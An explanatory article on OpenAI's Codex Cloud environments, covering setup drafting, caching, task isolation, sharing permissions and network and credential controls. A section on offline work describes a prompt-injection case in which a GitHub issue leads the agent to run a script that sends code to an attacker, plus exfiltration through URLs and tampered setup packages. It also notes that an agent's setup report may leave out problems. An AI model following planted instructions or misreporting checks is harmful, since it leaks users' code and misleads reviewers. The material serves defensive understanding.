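# Reusable and shared cloud environments in OpenAI's Codex

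## Codex and its cloud service before September 2026

On 29 September 2026, at its developer conference DevDay, OpenAI released a new version of Codex Cloud, which runs its coding agent, Codex, on computers that OpenAI manages. A developer now prepares an environment once, with the code, tools, settings, network rules and credentials that a project needs, and publishes it. One person or a whole team can then start tasks from that saved setup. In *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, VeitB (2026) promised less setup and faster starts, and said that developers could close their laptops while their agents kept working.

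Codex had worked in the cloud since May 2025, although Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, put the DevDay news under the heading "Codex moves into the cloud". The earlier Codex Cloud already had environments, let colleagues share them, and kept prepared machines for reuse over a few hours. A script prepared each machine with the internet on and the credentials present. The service then removed the credentials and, by default, cut the connection, and only after that did the agent start work.

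### What a coding agent does

Codex combines a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of both, with software that carries out the model's commands on a computer. If someone asks an ordinary chatbot to fix a bug, it returns code that the person must paste in, run and quite possibly correct. A coding agent such as Codex does those steps itself. It reads the files that look relevant, edits them, runs the program or its tests, and checks the output. That output is added to the model's input, so the model can use a failed test to decide on its next edit. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another command.

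The checking step in this loop depends heavily on how the computer is set up. Tests written for one version of Python may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the bug, and without the project's libraries they may not run at all. An agent on a badly prepared machine can still edit code, but it can't reliably check whether its changes work.

A project's code is kept in a repository, which holds its files and a record of every change to them. Many teams keep their repositories on GitHub, a hosting site. Each saved change is a commit, and developers try out changes on branches, parallel versions of the project that don't affect the main one. To propose merging a branch into the main version, a developer opens a pull request, which others can review before anyone merges it. Reviewers usually read the changes as a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. Pull requests are a natural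 checkpoint for an agent's work because its edits can wait there until a person accepts them.

An agent that runs commands also needs limits. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* defines a sandbox as something that limits what a program can access while it runs, and mentions virtual machines and containers as two popular ways to build one. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software, with its own operating system. A container is lighter. It gives programs their own files and view of the system, but shares the core of the operating system with whatever else runs on the same computer.

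On a developer's own laptop, Codex works among the developer's existing files and tools rather than in a container, and the operating system's own controls restrict its commands. OpenAI chose this approach because many laptops have customized setups that are hard to reproduce in a container. It acknowledges that under the default settings commands can read widely, possibly including configuration files with keys in them, and that an agent could plant malicious code in an installed package that the developer's editor later runs outside the sandbox. A container in the cloud avoids most of this exposure because it holds only what somebody has put there. Environments exist to handle the work of setting up that container.

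### From the preview to DevDay

The cloud agent came out as a research preview in May 2025, and OpenAI made Codex generally available on 6 October that year. OpenAI reported in *Codex is now generally available* (2025) that daily use had grown more than tenfold since early August. It also reported that nearly all its engineers used Codex and were merging 70% more pull requests each week. OpenAI gave no baseline for the 70% figure, which measures volume, not how closely anyone read the changes. By then, Codex was also reviewing almost every pull request at the company.

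Two of the October additions affected environments. Users could now tag Codex in a thread on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent would gather context from the conversation, choose an environment itself and reply with a link to the finished task. The other addition was the first set of administrator controls. Administrators of an organisation's account, which OpenAI calls a ChatGPT "workspace", could edit or delete its environments if it was on a Business, Edu or Enterprise plan. OpenAI suggested using these controls to remove sensitive information and clear out unused environments.

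By spring 2026, Codex did much more than write code. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (16 April 2026) announced that Codex could operate a user's computer, remember preferences and take on ongoing or repeatable work. The Codex app could also connect to remote development machines, which made the agent less tied to the user's own computer. More than 3 million developers used Codex each week in April, and by June OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly users of all kinds.

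OpenAI agreed to buy Ona on 11 June 2026. Ona, formerly Gitpod, is a start-up from Kiel, Germany, founded in 2020, that specialises in AI agents and secure cloud machines for software development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI buys Ona to push Codex toward long-running, autonomous coding tasks*. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that OpenAI had bought Promptfoo in March to strengthen the security of its OpenAI Frontier platform.

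OpenAI gave two reasons for buying Ona. First, Codex's most valuable work increasingly took hours or days rather than minutes, and OpenAI wanted people to be able to hand over such work without staying tied to the machine where it began. They would be able to check progress, give direction, make decisions and review results from anywhere. Second, organisations that use agents on their production systems want a say in where the agents run, what they can reach, how far each credential extends, what the logs record and how work is reviewed. Ona's technology offered persistent environments with these kinds of controls inside a customer's own cloud.

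Ona wrote that the goal was to give people more say over what is worth doing, not to take them out of the loop. The same post quotes a customer who called the "fire-and-forget mode" amazing. The two statements are consistent only if someone looks at the result afterwards.

At signing, the deal still needed regulatory approval, and Ona wrote that the two companies would remain separate and independent until it closed. DevDay came less than four months after the agreement, but it would be a guess to call the new Codex Cloud Ona's product under another name. Neither VeitB's announcement nor Shivam's report mentions Ona, and what OpenAI released in September differs from what it said it was buying in at least one large way. Ona's model puts agents inside the customer's own cloud, whereas Codex Cloud runs them on OpenAI's computers. The aims clearly overlap, but OpenAI has not said in either announcement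 whether the software does.

### One task in the earlier Codex Cloud

OpenAI instructed new users to open a settings page and connect a GitHub repository to an environment before their first task. Suppose a developer had done this for an online shop and then asked Codex to fix a page that miscalculated tax. The early June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes what would happen next.

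1. The service created a container and checked out the shop's repository at the branch or commit that the developer had selected. The container started from a standard image, a ready-made bundle of files and programs with common languages and tools in it. Developers could pin particular versions of Python, Node.js and other languages.
2. A setup script ran, with full internet access, and installed whatever else the project needed. For projects that used common package managers (the programs that fetch and install libraries), Codex could do this automatically. More complicated projects supplied their own script.
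3. The service removed the environment's secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, and applied its internet settings. Unless someone had changed them, the agent had no internet access at all.
4. The agent went through its loop of commands, editing the tax code, running checks and trying to confirm that the fix worked. If the repository contained a file named `AGENTS.md`, the agent used it to find the project's own commands for testing the code and scanning it for errors.
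5. The agent presented its answer together with a diff of every file it had changed. The developer could then open a pull request or ask for further work.

The third step depended on the difference between environment variables and secrets, two ways of storing a value. Environment variables, which are named settings that programs can look up, stayed available for the whole task. Secrets had an extra layer of encryption, and only the setup script could use them. This restriction made sense for a password to a company's private library store, for example, because the script needed the password to download the libraries, and the agent afterwards needed only the libraries.

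This protection did not cover tokens stored as ordinary variables, which the agent could read. OpenAI described removing the secrets but did not mention cleaning up files that a setup script had written with them, so a password copied into a configuration file could presumably have stayed there. Developers who stored credentials as secrets also kept the agent from using them for legitimate work, such as querying a password-protected test database to check whether its fix worked. The September release instead uses placeholders that a proxy swaps for the real credentials.

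### Why the agent worked offline

OpenAI's main worry about connecting the agent was prompt injection, in which an agent reads text meant to make it follow someone else's instructions. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it can mistake one for the other.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide from the spring of 2026, describes how an attacker could use a GitHub issue to steal code through Codex. In its example, a user asks Codex to fix an issue that looks like a routine report of a script returning an error. The issue asks the reader to run the script and provide the output. The script is a single line that posts the project's latest commit to the attacker's server, so if Codex runs it to reproduce the bug, it leaks part of the company's code.

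By default, the attack fails at the last step because the request cannot leave the container. If a team had turned on internet access, the attack would still expose the code, but Codex should already have removed the passwords used by the setup script before the agent read the malicious report.

Teams could relax the first of these defences separately for each environment. They could let tasks reach every internet domain or only those on an allowlist, which they could write from scratch or build from OpenAI's preset of about 70 domains that developers commonly need for downloading software. They could also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which ordinarily fetch data, and block the types that ordinarily send or change it. This restriction would have stopped the attack in OpenAI's example. All outbound traffic went through a proxy, an intermediary server, whatever the settings.

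These safeguards could still fail. A request that only fetches a page can send out stolen data in its web address. The "common dependencies" preset list also included github.com, where anyone can post text, so an agent limited to that list could still read hostile instructions. OpenAI advised allowing only the necessary domains and always reviewing the agent's output and work log, which left much of the responsibility with the user.

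The two-phase design protected credentials from a misled agent, but it did much less to protect them from a tampered package. The setup phase was a separate weak point because it had both full internet access and the secrets. A fixed script leaves little opportunity for prompt injection, but if it installs a tampered package, it may run the attacker's code directly, and that code could read the secrets and send them out.

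### The twelve-hour cache

The earlier Codex Cloud kept a cache, a stored copy of a prepared container, for up to 12 hours. This let it avoid building a machine from scratch for every small request, which is slow.

The service made the copy by cloning the repository, checking out its default branch, running the setup script and saving the resulting state of the container. A later task could start from that saved state and skip the setup. The service switched to the branch the new task needed and, if the developer had written one, ran a short maintenance script to update libraries that had changed since the copy was made. Installed tools and libraries carried over between tasks. OpenAI described the saved state as the product of the setup script, so one task's edits to the code would not have appeared in the next person's task.

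The service discarded the cached copy when anyone changed the setup script, the maintenance script, the environment variables or the secrets. Changes to the repository did not trigger this, so if new code was incompatible with the cached copy, someone had to notice and press the "Reset cache" button.

How much time the cache saved seems to have varied. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, one developer described a project whose full setup often took 13 minutes or longer, including five to ten minutes spent on a single file for a code-analysis tool. The developer said that tasks changing a few lines still took 15 minutes with caching. Another user reported similar problems. Two complaints aren't enough to judge the cache's general performance, but they show why a developer might want a machine that stays set up.

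On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment also shared its cache, so a reset by one person affected all of them. Many people could have access. BYU, a university in Utah, warned people creating environments that the default setting let anyone in its ChatGPT organisation account view their code, and told them to choose "Only you" to prevent this. Sharing the cache saved colleagues from repeating the same setup, but it could also spread problems. If one run of the setup script had installed a tampered package, every colleague's task that resumed from that copy would have started with the package in place, for up to 12 hours or until somebody reset the cache.

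## How an environment is built and what each task keeps

In the earlier Codex Cloud, developers of complicated projects had to write a setup script themselves. In the September 2026 version, Codex drafts the setup, and the developer corrects, tests and publishes it. Every new task then starts from a copy of the published files. After that, the task and the environment change independently.

### Codex drafts the setup

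A developer starts in a browser or the desktop app and selects the GitHub repositories the project needs. Codex then inspects the code, according to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a guide that draws on OpenAI's documentation. It identifies the project's runtimes (the programs that run its code, such as Node.js for JavaScript), its package versions, and the tools and services it uses. It then prepares a machine to match and tests it.

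Repositories usually contain much of the information that Codex needs to build an environment. A JavaScript project, for instance, normally has a file listing its libraries and a "lockfile" that records the exact version of each one. Other requirements are known only to the developers or stored in their accounts elsewhere. Codex can't find the password to a company's private library store by reading code, and it may not be able to tell that the tests only pass with a particular set of sample data. The developer then supplies the missing access or tells Codex which versions and commands to use.

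Suppose the online shop with the miscalculated tax has separate repositories for its website and its pricing service. The developer selects both, since the bug could be in either. Codex works out that the pricing service needs PostgreSQL, a database program, then installs it and runs the tests. It can't download a private payments library, so the developer gives it access. Codex has also installed PostgreSQL 17, although the live shop still runs on 16. The tests might well have passed on either version, but the developer notices the difference and asks for 16.

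Every task started from the environment has all the selected repositories on its machine. CodeReport Global recommends selecting only those the work requires. For the shop, that would mean leaving out the company's payroll software, for example, even if the same developer works on both.

When Codex finishes, the developer gets a setup report. CodeReport Global advises reading it together with the prepared files and resolving any unfinished work before saving and publishing. It makes sense to check both, because the report is Codex's account of its own work and later tasks will copy the files. A report could correctly state that all tests passed without mentioning that the database version is wrong or that a leftover file contains a password.

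Drafting an environment's setup probably uses some of a plan's allowance, since the model has to inspect the project. According to OpenAI's help page *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, standard environments had no separate charge for virtual machines at launch, but model use counts towards the plan's normal limits. A team would make up for that usage if later tasks no longer had to work out the same setup.

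### The install script and the start skill

An environment has an install script that prepares libraries and other files, and a "start skill" for starting the project's services. In Codex, a skill is a reusable set of instructions for a particular job.

CodeReport Global gives four setup commands for a typical JavaScript project that uses pnpm, a package manager:

```
corepack enable
pnpm install --frozen-lockfile
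pnpm test
pnpm lint
```

The first command makes the project's package manager, pnpm, available. The second installs the library versions recorded in the lockfile. Its `--frozen-lockfile` option makes pnpm stop with an error if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of libraries. Without that option, pnpm could choose new versions to resolve the mismatch, so two builds of the same environment might differ. The last two commands run the project's tests and its linter, which scans code for likely errors and style violations. They only check the setup. None of these commands are specific to Codex, and other projects would need different ones.

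The start skill is necessary because a published environment consists of saved files. A new task can copy the installed database program, but copying files doesn't start the database, which runs as a process in the computer's memory. For the shop, the start skill might instruct Codex to start PostgreSQL, wait until it accepts connections, load some sample products, start the website and check that the front page opens.

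It's easy to leave out the steps that wait for services to start and check that they're ready. A database can take several seconds to become ready, and tests that run too early will fail for reasons unrelated to the code. An agent might then look for a bug that doesn't exist, or "fix" working code. With written instructions rather than only a fixed script, Codex can presumably also handle small surprises, such as another program already using the network port the website needs.

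In the earlier Codex Cloud, a setup could also succeed and still leave the agent without something it needed, because only part of the prepared state carried over. OpenAI warned that setup scripts ran in a separate command-line session from the agent, so a variable set with the usual `export` command was gone by the time the agent began work. Developers had to write the variable into a startup file or enter it in the environment's settings.

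The desktop app can also generate a first version of a project's `AGENTS.md` file when a user enters the command `/init`, according to OpenAI.

### Testing and publishing

CodeReport Global tells developers to test services before publishing rather than assume that a new task will inherit the state of their own machine. A laptop used for years may have a database that starts at login, a tool installed for another project and a forgotten configuration file. The shop's tests may depend on all of these, but none will be on the cloud machine unless Codex or the developer puts them there.

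Publishing makes the prepared setup the starting point for new tasks. The guide suggests beginning with a small task on a non-critical issue, asking for a narrow change, the relevant tests and a short report of the files changed and checks run. Because this task starts from a fresh copy, it also tests the environment in a way the preparation couldn't. If Codex started the database by hand during setup and left that step out of the start skill, the omission will show up in this first task.

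A successful setup test shows that the existing code runs on the prepared machine, but Codex's next change could still be wrong. So the guide's sample request for a library update tells Codex to run the existing tests, not to claim that a check passed unless it ran, and to report any failures it could not resolve. For a first attempt, CodeReport Global recommends a private environment with a single repository and few reachable internet domains.

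OpenAI has since made it easier to get started. In November, its help page listed only desktop and web for creating and publishing environments. On 2 December 2026, Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reported that users could also create or edit them on an iPhone. Codex Cloud now works with GitLab, another site for hosting code, and with GitHub Enterprise Cloud. Subscribers on Plus, Pro and Business plans can also skip the setup and start a project in a default environment with no repository attached.

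The same update cut the average time to connect to a cloud environment by 40%, from 2.54 to 1.52 seconds. These figures don't measure how long the shop's database takes to start or how long Codex needs to draft a setup.

### What carries over

A new task starts on its own isolated machine with the published environment's files. An existing task continues with its own saved files, including uncommitted changes and any tools installed during the work, so a developer who returns to the tax bug the next morning should find both still there.

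This separation goes further than the usual arrangement on a laptop. OpenAI notes that the version of Codex that runs in a terminal can keep separate tasks in separate Git worktrees, which are extra working folders that belong to the same repository. Two agents can then edit the same file without overwriting each other's changes. But the folders are still on one computer, so if one agent upgrades the database program or stops a service, the other is affected too. In Codex Cloud, each task has its own machine, so two tasks can run different versions of the same database.

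To change an environment, someone edits it and publishes it again. Republishing changes the starting point for new tasks but leaves the files of existing tasks alone. This protects work in progress, so an agent's version of Python doesn't change halfway through a repair. But it also means that a correction to the environment doesn't reach tasks that have already started.

Code changes much more often than tools do, so republishing an environment after every commit would be tedious. Codex Cloud can instead refresh the environment's repositories in the background and keep its dependency caches, which store libraries it has already downloaded. A new task can then start with recent code without downloading every library again.

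New code doesn't always work with the older libraries in a prepared environment. If Wednesday's commit requires a new payments library, a copy prepared on Monday may not contain it, and someone has to install it before the tests can run. Codex can find the required version in the lockfile. If the commit instead requires a newer database program, which a JavaScript lockfile wouldn't normally record, the team probably needs to update the environment and publish it again.

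### An example with three tasks

Suppose the shop's team publishes version 1 of its environment on Monday, with PostgreSQL 16. Two developers each start a task. In task A, Codex works on the tax bug. It installs a tool for reading PDF files to check the totals on invoices, and edits the tax code but doesn't commit the changes. In task B, Codex rewrites the text of the checkout page.

On Tuesday the company decides to move the shop to PostgreSQL 17, and the team publishes version 2 of the environment with the newer database. On Wednesday a third developer starts task C, to add gift cards. Nobody has changed the database version in task A or B.

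| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Database | PostgreSQL 16 | PostgreSQL 16 | PostgreSQL 17 |
| PDF tool | Yes | No | No |
| Uncommitted tax fix | Yes | No | No |
| New checkout text | No | Yes | No |

Task C has the newer database because it started after version 2 came out. It doesn't have the PDF tool, even though Codex installed it two days earlier in a task that began from the same environment. What an agent installs during a task stays in that task. If the team wants the tool everywhere, someone has to add it to the environment, most likely in the install script, and publish a version 3. Version 3 wouldn't change tasks A, B or C either.

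The tax fix can reach other tasks through GitHub. Once Codex or the developer commits it and the team merges it into the main branch, a background refresh can bring it into the environment's copy of the repository. Later tasks will then start with the fix, and nobody has to republish anything. Task B, which is already under way, would have to fetch the merged change from GitHub.

The table also shows that task A's tests run against PostgreSQL 16. The shop is moving to 17, so the fix could pass every test and still fail on the newer database. The developer could ask Codex to upgrade the database within task A, or put the fix on a branch and test it in a new task that starts from version 2. Someone who knew only that the team had "updated the environment" on Tuesday might not realise that one of these steps was necessary.

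The problem is more serious if a package in version 1 turns out to be malicious. If the team removes it in version 2, task C is safe, but tasks A and B still have the package, and republishing won't remove it. The team would have to find every task that started from version 1 and clean or abandon it. Because a published environment is meant to outlast the old 12-hour cache, an unnoticed malicious package could also spread to new tasks for much longer. Teams face a related problem when they republish to withdraw access.

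### Is it a persistent shared workspace?

In the September release, the prepared setup persists, and a team can share it. Each task's working files also persist, but they are separate from those of other tasks. Codex still uses sandboxes, although some press reports described the release as a persistent shared workspace that replaces them.

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, the launch announcement of May 2025, described an agent that could work on many tasks in parallel, each in its own cloud sandbox with the user's repository already loaded. The new version keeps this separation, but a team can now publish and maintain the setup behind the sandboxes instead of relying on a temporary cache. VeitB called the environments "reusable", which is a better description than "shared workspace".

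The confusion may come partly from the word "workspace", which has at least three meanings in writing about Codex. OpenAI uses it for an organisation's ChatGPT account, so a "workspace-shared environment" is a setup that the organisation's members can use. CodeReport Global writes that each task starts in its own isolated workspace, meaning the task's machine and files. IlSoftware.it's *OpenAI amplia Codex*, an Italian report on the December update, uses the Italian equivalent, "spazio di lavoro", for the environment, which a user prepares and links to a project on GitHub or GitLab. A reader who combined these meanings could easily conclude that a whole company's agents work in one place.

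Without isolation, the shop's three tasks could have interfered with one another. The upgrade to PostgreSQL 17 would have changed the database while tasks A and B were using it. Codex might have tested the new checkout text together with an unfinished tax fix, and a failure would have been hard to attribute to either. An agent that followed malicious instructions in one task could have left an altered file for the next agent to run. Isolation prevents these direct effects but duplicates some work, since each task has to start its own services and may have to install the same extra tool.

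Isolated tasks can still affect one another through things outside their machines. If A and B share a company test database instead of each running its own, an agent in one task can delete records that the other depends on. Both tasks can also push changes to the same repository. Publishing a new version of the environment affects every task that starts from it afterwards. If a bad file gets from one task to another, the first places to look are therefore the repository, the environment and any shared services.

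OpenAI also offers features that deliberately connect tasks, so running tasks on separate machines doesn't by itself keep them secret from each other. OpenAI lists tools in the terminal version of Codex that let agents open, read or fork other tasks (forking starts a new task from a copy of an existing one). It doesn't list these tools for Codex Cloud in particular.

According to IlSoftware.it, developers can follow the agent as it works, try the resulting application through a private preview link, or connect to the task's machine by SSH, a standard method for controlling another computer over an encrypted connection. Punto Informatico adds that someone has to enable SSH access first. If a developer logs in and installs a missing tool by hand, the tool should exist only in that task, like the PDF reader in task A. The next task will start without it unless someone also adds it to the environment.

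### Why work should still go into Git

Codex Cloud saves a task's files, but this saved state does not replace source control, the record of changes that Git keeps. OpenAI therefore recommends that users commit important work, according to CodeReport Global.

A task's saved files contain only the current version of the project, while a commit keeps the version that existed when it was made. If Codex had a working tax fix at noon and broke it at three o'clock while tidying up, the saved files contain the broken version. A developer who committed at noon can go back to the working one. Without that commit, Codex may be able to reconstruct the earlier code from the conversation, but this isn't certain.

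Colleagues can't rely on a task's saved files either, because sharing an environment doesn't give them access to another person's tasks. If the developer of task A goes on holiday without committing the fix, new tasks that teammates start from the same environment won't include it.

Codex can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long conversation it "compacts" earlier material into a shorter form. OpenAI says that if Codex keeps reporting this step without making progress, the user should stop the task and start a new chat with a short summary of the goal and the work completed. In Codex Cloud, a new task begins from the published environment, without the old task's uncommitted edits. The developer can explain in the summary what the tax fix was supposed to do, but would still need to transfer the code, most obviously through Git.

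It is also unclear how long OpenAI keeps a task's files, since neither its help page nor CodeReport Global's guide gives a period. Users can reasonably expect to find their files the next day, because that is much of the design's purpose. They have no firm basis for expecting the same after six months, so it would be unwise to leave the only copy of anything valuable in a task.

A commit alone doesn't fully solve this, because Git first records it in the copy of the repository on the task's machine. A copy exists elsewhere only after someone "pushes" the commit to GitHub or GitLab. To protect the tax fix, a developer should therefore make sure it has reached a branch on the hosting site. Opening a pull request also does this.

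People who start in the new default environment can build a prototype without connecting a repository, so they may have no hosted project to save the work to. Until they create one or copy the files elsewhere, the task may hold the only version.

Committing everything on the machine would also be a mistake. CodeReport Global advises users to check the diff for secrets, generated files and unrelated edits. In task A, the tax code and its new tests belong in the commit. The sample invoices that Codex produced while testing probably don't, and a configuration file with a database password certainly doesn't. Deleting that file in a later commit would still leave the password in Git's history, where anyone with access to the repository can find it.

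## Who can create, share and use an environment

A shared environment gives colleagues a prepared machine to copy, along with its settings and any credentials its creator attached for general use. It doesn't let them open one another's tasks or edit the environment. Most controls over who can create, share or use an environment are in the organisation's ChatGPT account rather than in the environment.

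### What colleagues receive

A colleague who starts a task from the online shop's environment gets its repositories, database program, install script and network rules. CodeReport Global warns that sharing can also reveal how the environment is configured, and advises inspecting the prepared files and shared credentials before giving more people access. For example, a password left in a configuration file or an ordinary environment variable is available to everyone who can start a task. Network secrets hide a credential's value, but a task can still use the access the credential provides. Secrets in a developer's personal vault are available only to that developer.

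It's less clear how sharing an environment affects access to source code. GitHub separately controls who can read each repository, and in the earlier Codex Cloud those people weren't necessarily the same ones who could use an environment. *Admin Setup*, OpenAI's guide to that version, states that members who had connected a GitHub account could create tasks in a shared environment, and that members with access to the repository could also push pull requests. This wording suggests that some people could run tasks on code they couldn't open on GitHub. BYU's warning that the default setting exposed code to the whole organisation account suggests the same.

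For the new version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) state only that members need "the required access" to use a shared environment. A team could check whether this includes access to the repository on GitHub by testing with an account that doesn't have it. Until then, it's safest to assume that everyone the environment is shared with can see the code.

Tasks remain personal, so sharing a Codex environment doesn't let colleagues review the results of each other's coding tasks or edit their instructions. Authorised teammates can do both with "team tasks", a separate feature that OpenAI released on the same day, which lets colleagues on Enterprise accounts maintain recurring work together in ChatGPT.

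### From the plan to the environment's own setting

Codex comes with every ChatGPT plan, including Free and Go, but OpenAI offers Codex Cloud only to eligible accounts on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Healthcare and Education plans. Customers can use Codex Cloud for work covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, once they have signed a qualifying agreement, according to IT之家's *OpenAI Codex 云端升级，可借助浏览器与桌面环境开发并测试应用*, a Chinese news report of 2 December 2026.

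People with Guest, K–12 (school) or Enterprise view-only seats, which are types of membership within an account, can't create cloud environments. OpenAI doesn't say whether they can start tasks from an environment someone else has shared. It doesn't list Codex-only seats, which provide Codex without the rest of ChatGPT, among the exclusions.

Members of an organisation also need cloud access, which is off by default for Enterprise accounts. It is separate from permission to run Codex on a laptop, so a company can allow one without the other.

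Enterprise accounts that had already set cloud access for the earlier Codex Cloud keep that setting. Administrators who enabled access in 2025 were approving a service that removed secrets before the agent started work. The same setting now gives members access to a version in which the agent can use credentials through a proxy. Those administrators have good reason to review the setting, though they don't have to.

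Organisations can give different people different access through role-based access control. An account owner combines permissions into a custom role, then assigns it to individual members or groups. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* lists this system for Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers accounts, but not for Business. Business accounts have four built-in roles (owner, admin, analytics viewer and member). It's unclear how a Business account would let only some ordinary members manage shared environments.

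An eligible member needs only cloud access to create and edit personal environments. To create or edit shared ones, the member also needs the "Manage workspace environments" permission, which is off by default.

The earlier version divided these rights differently. A setting called "Allow members to administer Codex" let people edit and delete environments and view the organisation's Codex statistics. An environment's creator could also give colleagues edit access by adding their email addresses. OpenAI says the old cloud-access settings carry over, but doesn't say whether these editing rights do. Teams that relied on them may need to check who can still edit their environments.

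The last control is "Who can use", a setting on the environment itself. CodeReport Global advises checking it before publishing to an organisation account, which may include more people than the developer expects. For example, OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes external members, whose email domains the account hasn't verified. These could easily include contractors.

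New employees may also join the account without an invitation. OpenAI warns in a quickstart for Enterprise administrators that automatic account creation may already be on when a company sets up its account. If it is, people who sign in with an email address at a verified company domain become members. Any environment open to the whole account is presumably open to them too.

### Why "Off" doesn't always remove a permission

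A member can hold several custom roles at once and has every permission that any of them grants. For most permissions, each role can be set to "On", which grants the permission, "Off", which withholds it through that role, or "Default", which follows the setting for the whole account.

Suppose the shop creates a role for contractors with environment management set to "Off". One contractor also belongs to the group that maintains the company's development tools, and that group's role has the permission set to "On". The contractor can therefore edit shared environments unless an owner changes the group's role or removes the contractor from the group.

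Roles set to "Default" can also cause surprises, because they all start granting environment management if someone turns it on for the whole account. Leaving the permission off for the account and turning it on in a single role is probably the easiest arrangement to check. OpenAI's description of roles doesn't mention "Manage workspace environments" by name, and some permissions have only "On" and "Off", so the choices for this one may differ. Changes can take up to five minutes to apply.

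Roles can't override the limits of a plan or seat. For example, a person with an Enterprise view-only seat can't create an environment, even if their role allows it.

Admins may be able to grant the permission, even though only owners can create or assign custom roles. OpenAI lets admins manage groups, and members inherit the roles assigned to their groups, so an admin could apparently give a developer the maintainers' role by adding them to the maintainers' group. Admins may also be able to edit existing roles.

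Enterprise accounts can also have group managers, members who handle selected administrative work for one group. If an owner allows it, group managers can change permitted settings on the group's roles, according to OpenAI's *Managing groups and group managers in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. Editing a role that several groups share affects all of them.

### Three people at the online shop

Suppose the shop has an Enterprise account and has never used Codex in the cloud. Ruth owns the account, Omar maintains the developers' tools, and Helen writes code for the website. All three have seats that let them create environments.

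Ruth first turns on cloud access. She needs to be an owner for this part because, according to OpenAI's table of built-in roles, only owners can manage account settings. OpenAI's guides often use "admin" loosely for anyone who runs an account. She leaves environment management off for the whole account and creates a role called "Environment maintainers" with the permission on. She assigns this role to a group whose only member is Omar.

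Omar can now prepare and test the shop's environment. He then checks "Who can use", makes the environment available to the website developers and publishes it. Helen opens Codex on her phone, chooses the environment and starts a task to add gift cards, without having to set anything up.

| | Ruth, owner | Omar, maintainer | Helen, user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | The account's members, roles and settings; her own tasks | The shared environment's setup; his own tasks | The prepared files on her task's machine; her own tasks |
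| Can change | Who has cloud access and who maintains environments | The shared environment; his personal environments | Files in her own tasks; her personal environments |
| Can start | Tasks from any environment open to her | Tasks from the shared environment or his own | Tasks from the shared environment or her own |

Being an owner doesn't necessarily let Ruth edit Omar's environment. OpenAI requires "Manage workspace environments" for that and mentions no exception for owners. She could presumably give herself the role, though, so the requirement divides responsibilities more than it restricts her.

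Omar can change what every new task starts with, but sharing the environment doesn't let him see the tasks themselves. If he later finds a malicious package in the environment, he can't open Helen's gift-card task to check whether the package is there too. He would have to ask her, or ask Ruth whether the company's compliance records show which tasks were affected.

Suppose Helen wants a newer version of Node.js than the shared environment contains. She can ask Codex to install it in her task, where it will stay, or ask Omar to update the environment for everyone. If she has access to the same repositories, she can also make a personal environment with them and put whatever she likes in it. She doesn't need Omar's agreement or the maintainers' role to do this.

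This last option lets members bypass an approved setup. If Ruth withholds "Manage workspace environments", Helen can't change the shared environment, but she doesn't have to use it either. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe a way to give members cloud access while confining them to shared environments. If Omar has limited the shared environment to a few internet domains, Helen could allow more in her own. To stop her, Ruth would need an account-wide restriction, such as the "Agent Security" settings that CodeReport Global mentions.

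There is a reasonable case for letting Helen do this, since developers need somewhere to experiment and a personal environment lets her try the newer Node.js without affecting anyone else's work. If it works, Omar can add it to the shared environment. But the company shouldn't assume that every cloud task runs under the settings Omar chose.

### Who approves the settings?

When Omar publishes the shop's environment, he approves its network rules and credentials. Ruth gave him permission to maintain shared environments, but she may never have looked at the one he made. If Helen assumes that the company has approved the rules and credentials, she is relying on one colleague's judgement.

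OpenAI's help pages on Codex plans, roles, members and Enterprise setup don't mention a second person checking a shared environment before publication. Neither do OpenAI's release notes or CodeReport Global's guide.

OpenAI's closest guidance on approving shared environments is general advice in the Enterprise quickstart. It tells companies to decide which Codex activities "should require additional review or approval", and suggests a small administrator group to look after settings and policies. A company could include publishing an environment among those activities, but it would have to organise the review itself. The quickstart also lists things to re-examine regularly, including owners, admins, custom roles and access to Codex, but the list doesn't mention shared environments.

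Many teams control changes to ordinary code more strictly than changes to environments. GitHub lets them require approval from someone other than the author before a pull request can be merged. Under such a rule, Omar would need a colleague's approval to merge a one-line change to the code that handles taxes, but he could publish an environment on his own that gives every new task access to another internet domain or a shared credential.

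A second check would probably be a waste of time for two developers who use a test database and no shared credentials. It makes much more sense for a team of forty whose environment can reach a payment provider. Omar could easily miss his own mistake. For instance, if he has access to every repository, he may not notice that he has included one that half the team isn't supposed to read. Someone with Helen's access would be more likely to spot it.

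The shop could get part of the way there with tools it already has. Omar could keep the installation commands in a file in the repository and have the environment's install script run it, so that colleagues review changes as a pull request. This wouldn't cover the network rules, the credentials or the choice of users, which are settings in Codex Cloud. For those, Ruth could give a second developer the maintainers' role and ask both maintainers to check each other's changes before publishing, though either could still publish alone. OpenAI has recorded changes to Codex policies and configurations in audit logs since 11 September, but doesn't say whether publishing an environment counts as such a change.

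## Network access, secrets and private networks

When Omar publishes the online shop's environment, he decides which internet domains its tasks can reach and which credentials they can use. The earlier Codex Cloud removed secrets before the agent started work. In the new version, Codex can use credentials throughout a task. A proxy can hide the credentials' values from the agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with the credentials.

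### Choosing which sites a task can reach

An environment's network settings include a "Package managers" preset and a "Custom domains only" option. The preset presumably covers sites that supply libraries, such as npm for JavaScript. With custom domains, the team writes the allowlist itself. CodeReport Global recommends starting with either and adding only the domains the work needs. Wider access also appears to be possible, as the earlier service let teams allow every domain.

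The guide doesn't specify which internet access setting a new environment starts with. The agent had no internet access by default in the earlier service, but that may have changed. Omar should check the setting before he publishes the environment, especially if Codex drafted the rest of it.

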